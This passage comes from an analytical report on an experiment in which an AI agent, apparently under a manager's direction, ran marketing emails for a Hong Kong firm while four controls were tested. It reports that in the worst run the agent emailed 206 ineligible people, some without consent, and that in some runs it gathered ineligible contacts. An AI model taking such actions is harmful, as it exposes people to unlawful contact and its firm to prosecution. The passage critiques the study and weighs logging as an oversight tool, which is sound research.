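| All four controls | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 14 in 13 of the runs |

In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, of whom 206 were ineligible. The firm could not show that 131 of them had agreed to marketing. Contacting such people is an offence in Hong Kong, punishable by up to three years in prison.

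Voroshilov argues that the firm could not have shown a regulator how it had overseen the agent, because its only record would have been a folder of sent emails, each correct in itself. This slightly overstates the problem, since an examiner could have found the 206 ineligible recipients by checking the emails against the client database. But the emails would not have shown the agent's searches, so nobody could have seen that in some runs it gathered ineligible contacts without emailing any of them. The firm would also have had no proof that the agent had sometimes refused the manager's requests, which might have been the firm's best defence.

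The firm lacked a log because Voroshilov designed the scenario that way, so the experiment cannot show how many real firms lack one. Voroshilov also scored the results alone, used mainly one model, and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. Surveys by consultancies that sell record-keeping services deserve similar caution. A regulator could better estimate how many firms lack logs by running proof drills at 100 randomly chosen operators.

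Of the four controls, only the log did not change the agent's behaviour. It would give the firm evidence for a regulator, but it could prevent harm only if somebody read it, and the firm's only compliance adviser comes two days a month.
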